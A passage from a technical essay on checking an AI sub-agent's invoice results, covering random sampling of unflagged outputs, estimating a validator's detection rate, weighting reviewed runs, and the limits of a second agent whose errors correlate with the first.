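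Reviewing a random sample of unflagged results is an inefficient way to catch isolated errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 invoices are wrong, and a validator flags 127 results, including 32 of the wrong ones. The company reviews all the flagged results and a random 10% of the other 873, or 87. Those 87 reviews cost €261 at €3 each. On average, they catch fewer than two of the 18 remaining errors, which saves about €54 if each error costs €30.

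Sampling works better for repeated errors. If *k* results contain the same mistake, the chance that at least one enters the sample is approximately

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

If the sub-agent returns the subtotal on all 12 of one supplier's invoices, a 10% sample will include at least one of them about 72% of the time. When it does, the company can go back and correct the others.

The greater benefit is an estimate of how many wrong results the baseline passes. Suppose the reviewer finds two errors among 87 unflagged results every quarter for a year. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals, calculated on the assumption that the reviewer misses no errors.

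| | One quarter | Four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found in the sample | 2 of 87 | 8 of 349 |
| Share of unflagged results that are wrong | 2.3% (0.3% to 8.1%) | 2.3% (1.0% to 4.5%) |
| Wrong results passed by the validator | 20 (2 to 70) | 80 (35 to 156) |
| Wrong results flagged by the validator | 32 | 128 |
| Detection rate | 61% (31% to 93%) | 62% (45% to 79%) |

With one quarter's sample, the company can barely tell a good validator from a poor one. After a year, it can rule out a detection rate of 90%, provided neither the sub-agent nor its work has changed much.

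The reviews also supply trusted runs, but the company has to weight them. In one quarter it confirms 85 good results from the unflagged sample and 95 good results that the validator flagged by mistake. Without weights, these false alarms would make up 53% of the new trusted runs, although they are only 10% of all good runs, and the baseline would become far too wide. Leaving out the false alarms would make the baseline too narrow, and the validator would flag even more good work. Each sampled run stands for about ten unflagged ones, so it should count ten times as much as a flagged run.

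A simpler method is to check 100 of the 1,000 results, chosen at random regardless of score. About 95 will be good, and they need no weights. That is enough to set a threshold for one large task class, but a class with 1% of the invoices would gain only one run. The company can check a larger share of the results in rare classes if it keeps a separate baseline for each class.

### A second agent

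A second agent can process every invoice again without a reviewer, and a program can flag each result on which the two agents differ. This doubles the number of runs. The check adds less if the agents make the same mistakes, the problem that Melliar-Smith raised for alternative routines in a recovery block.

Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another set, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.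 Using another provider's model for the second agent therefore helps less than one might expect.

Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two good models would both choose the right answer and both be marked wrong. Comparing the models with random choice also sets a low standard, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. But a second agent still needs to avoid these plausible errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports an extreme case in which 37 models all failed the same 160 questions and, on one of them, all chose the same wrong answer out of nine.

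Judging a pair of agents requires knowing both how often they are wrong on the same task and how often their wrong answers agree. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines the two by measuring how often both models give the same wrong answer, out of all cases in which at least one is wrong.

In the invented example in the table below, two agents each get 50 of 1,000 invoices wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 2.5 invoices on average, and we assume they give the same wrong total on a tenth of those. In the correlated case, the second agent is wrong on 40% of the invoices that the first gets wrong, perhaps because both struggle with the same scans, and they give the same wrong total on 60% of the invoices they both get wrong.

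| Per 1,000 invoices | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents wrong | 2.5 | 20 |
| Both give the same wrong total | 0.25 | 12 |
| Invoices on which the agents differ | 97.25 | 68 |
| First agent's errors caught | 99.5% | 76% |
| Agreed totals that are wrong | 0.03% | 1.3% |
| Same wrong total, when at least one agent is wrong | 0.3% | 15% |

Correlation makes an agreed total almost 50 times as likely to be wrong. It also reduces the number of disagreements, so the arrangement looks better to anyone who counts only those. Each agent is as accurate as before, so testing the agents separately wouldn't reveal the difference.

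Using the second agent as a judge doesn't avoid the problem. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also marked down stronger models for correct answers to questions it had got wrong. The researchers recommend calibrating each pair of model and judge on questions with known answers.

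The company can reduce the chance that both agents make the same error by giving the second agent different evidence. If the first agent reads the text extracted from an invoice, the second could read the image of the invoice or compare the total with the purchase order.

The company can test the second agent directly by giving it every invoice that the first is known to have got wrong and counting how often it returns the same wrong total. In the example above, one quarter's reviews found 34 errors, but the baseline had already flagged 32 of them. The second agent is most useful for errors the baseline misses, and the random sample found only two of those. Until the company has more, it can test the second agent on old invoices with planted errors of a believable size, such as one wrong digit in the extracted text.
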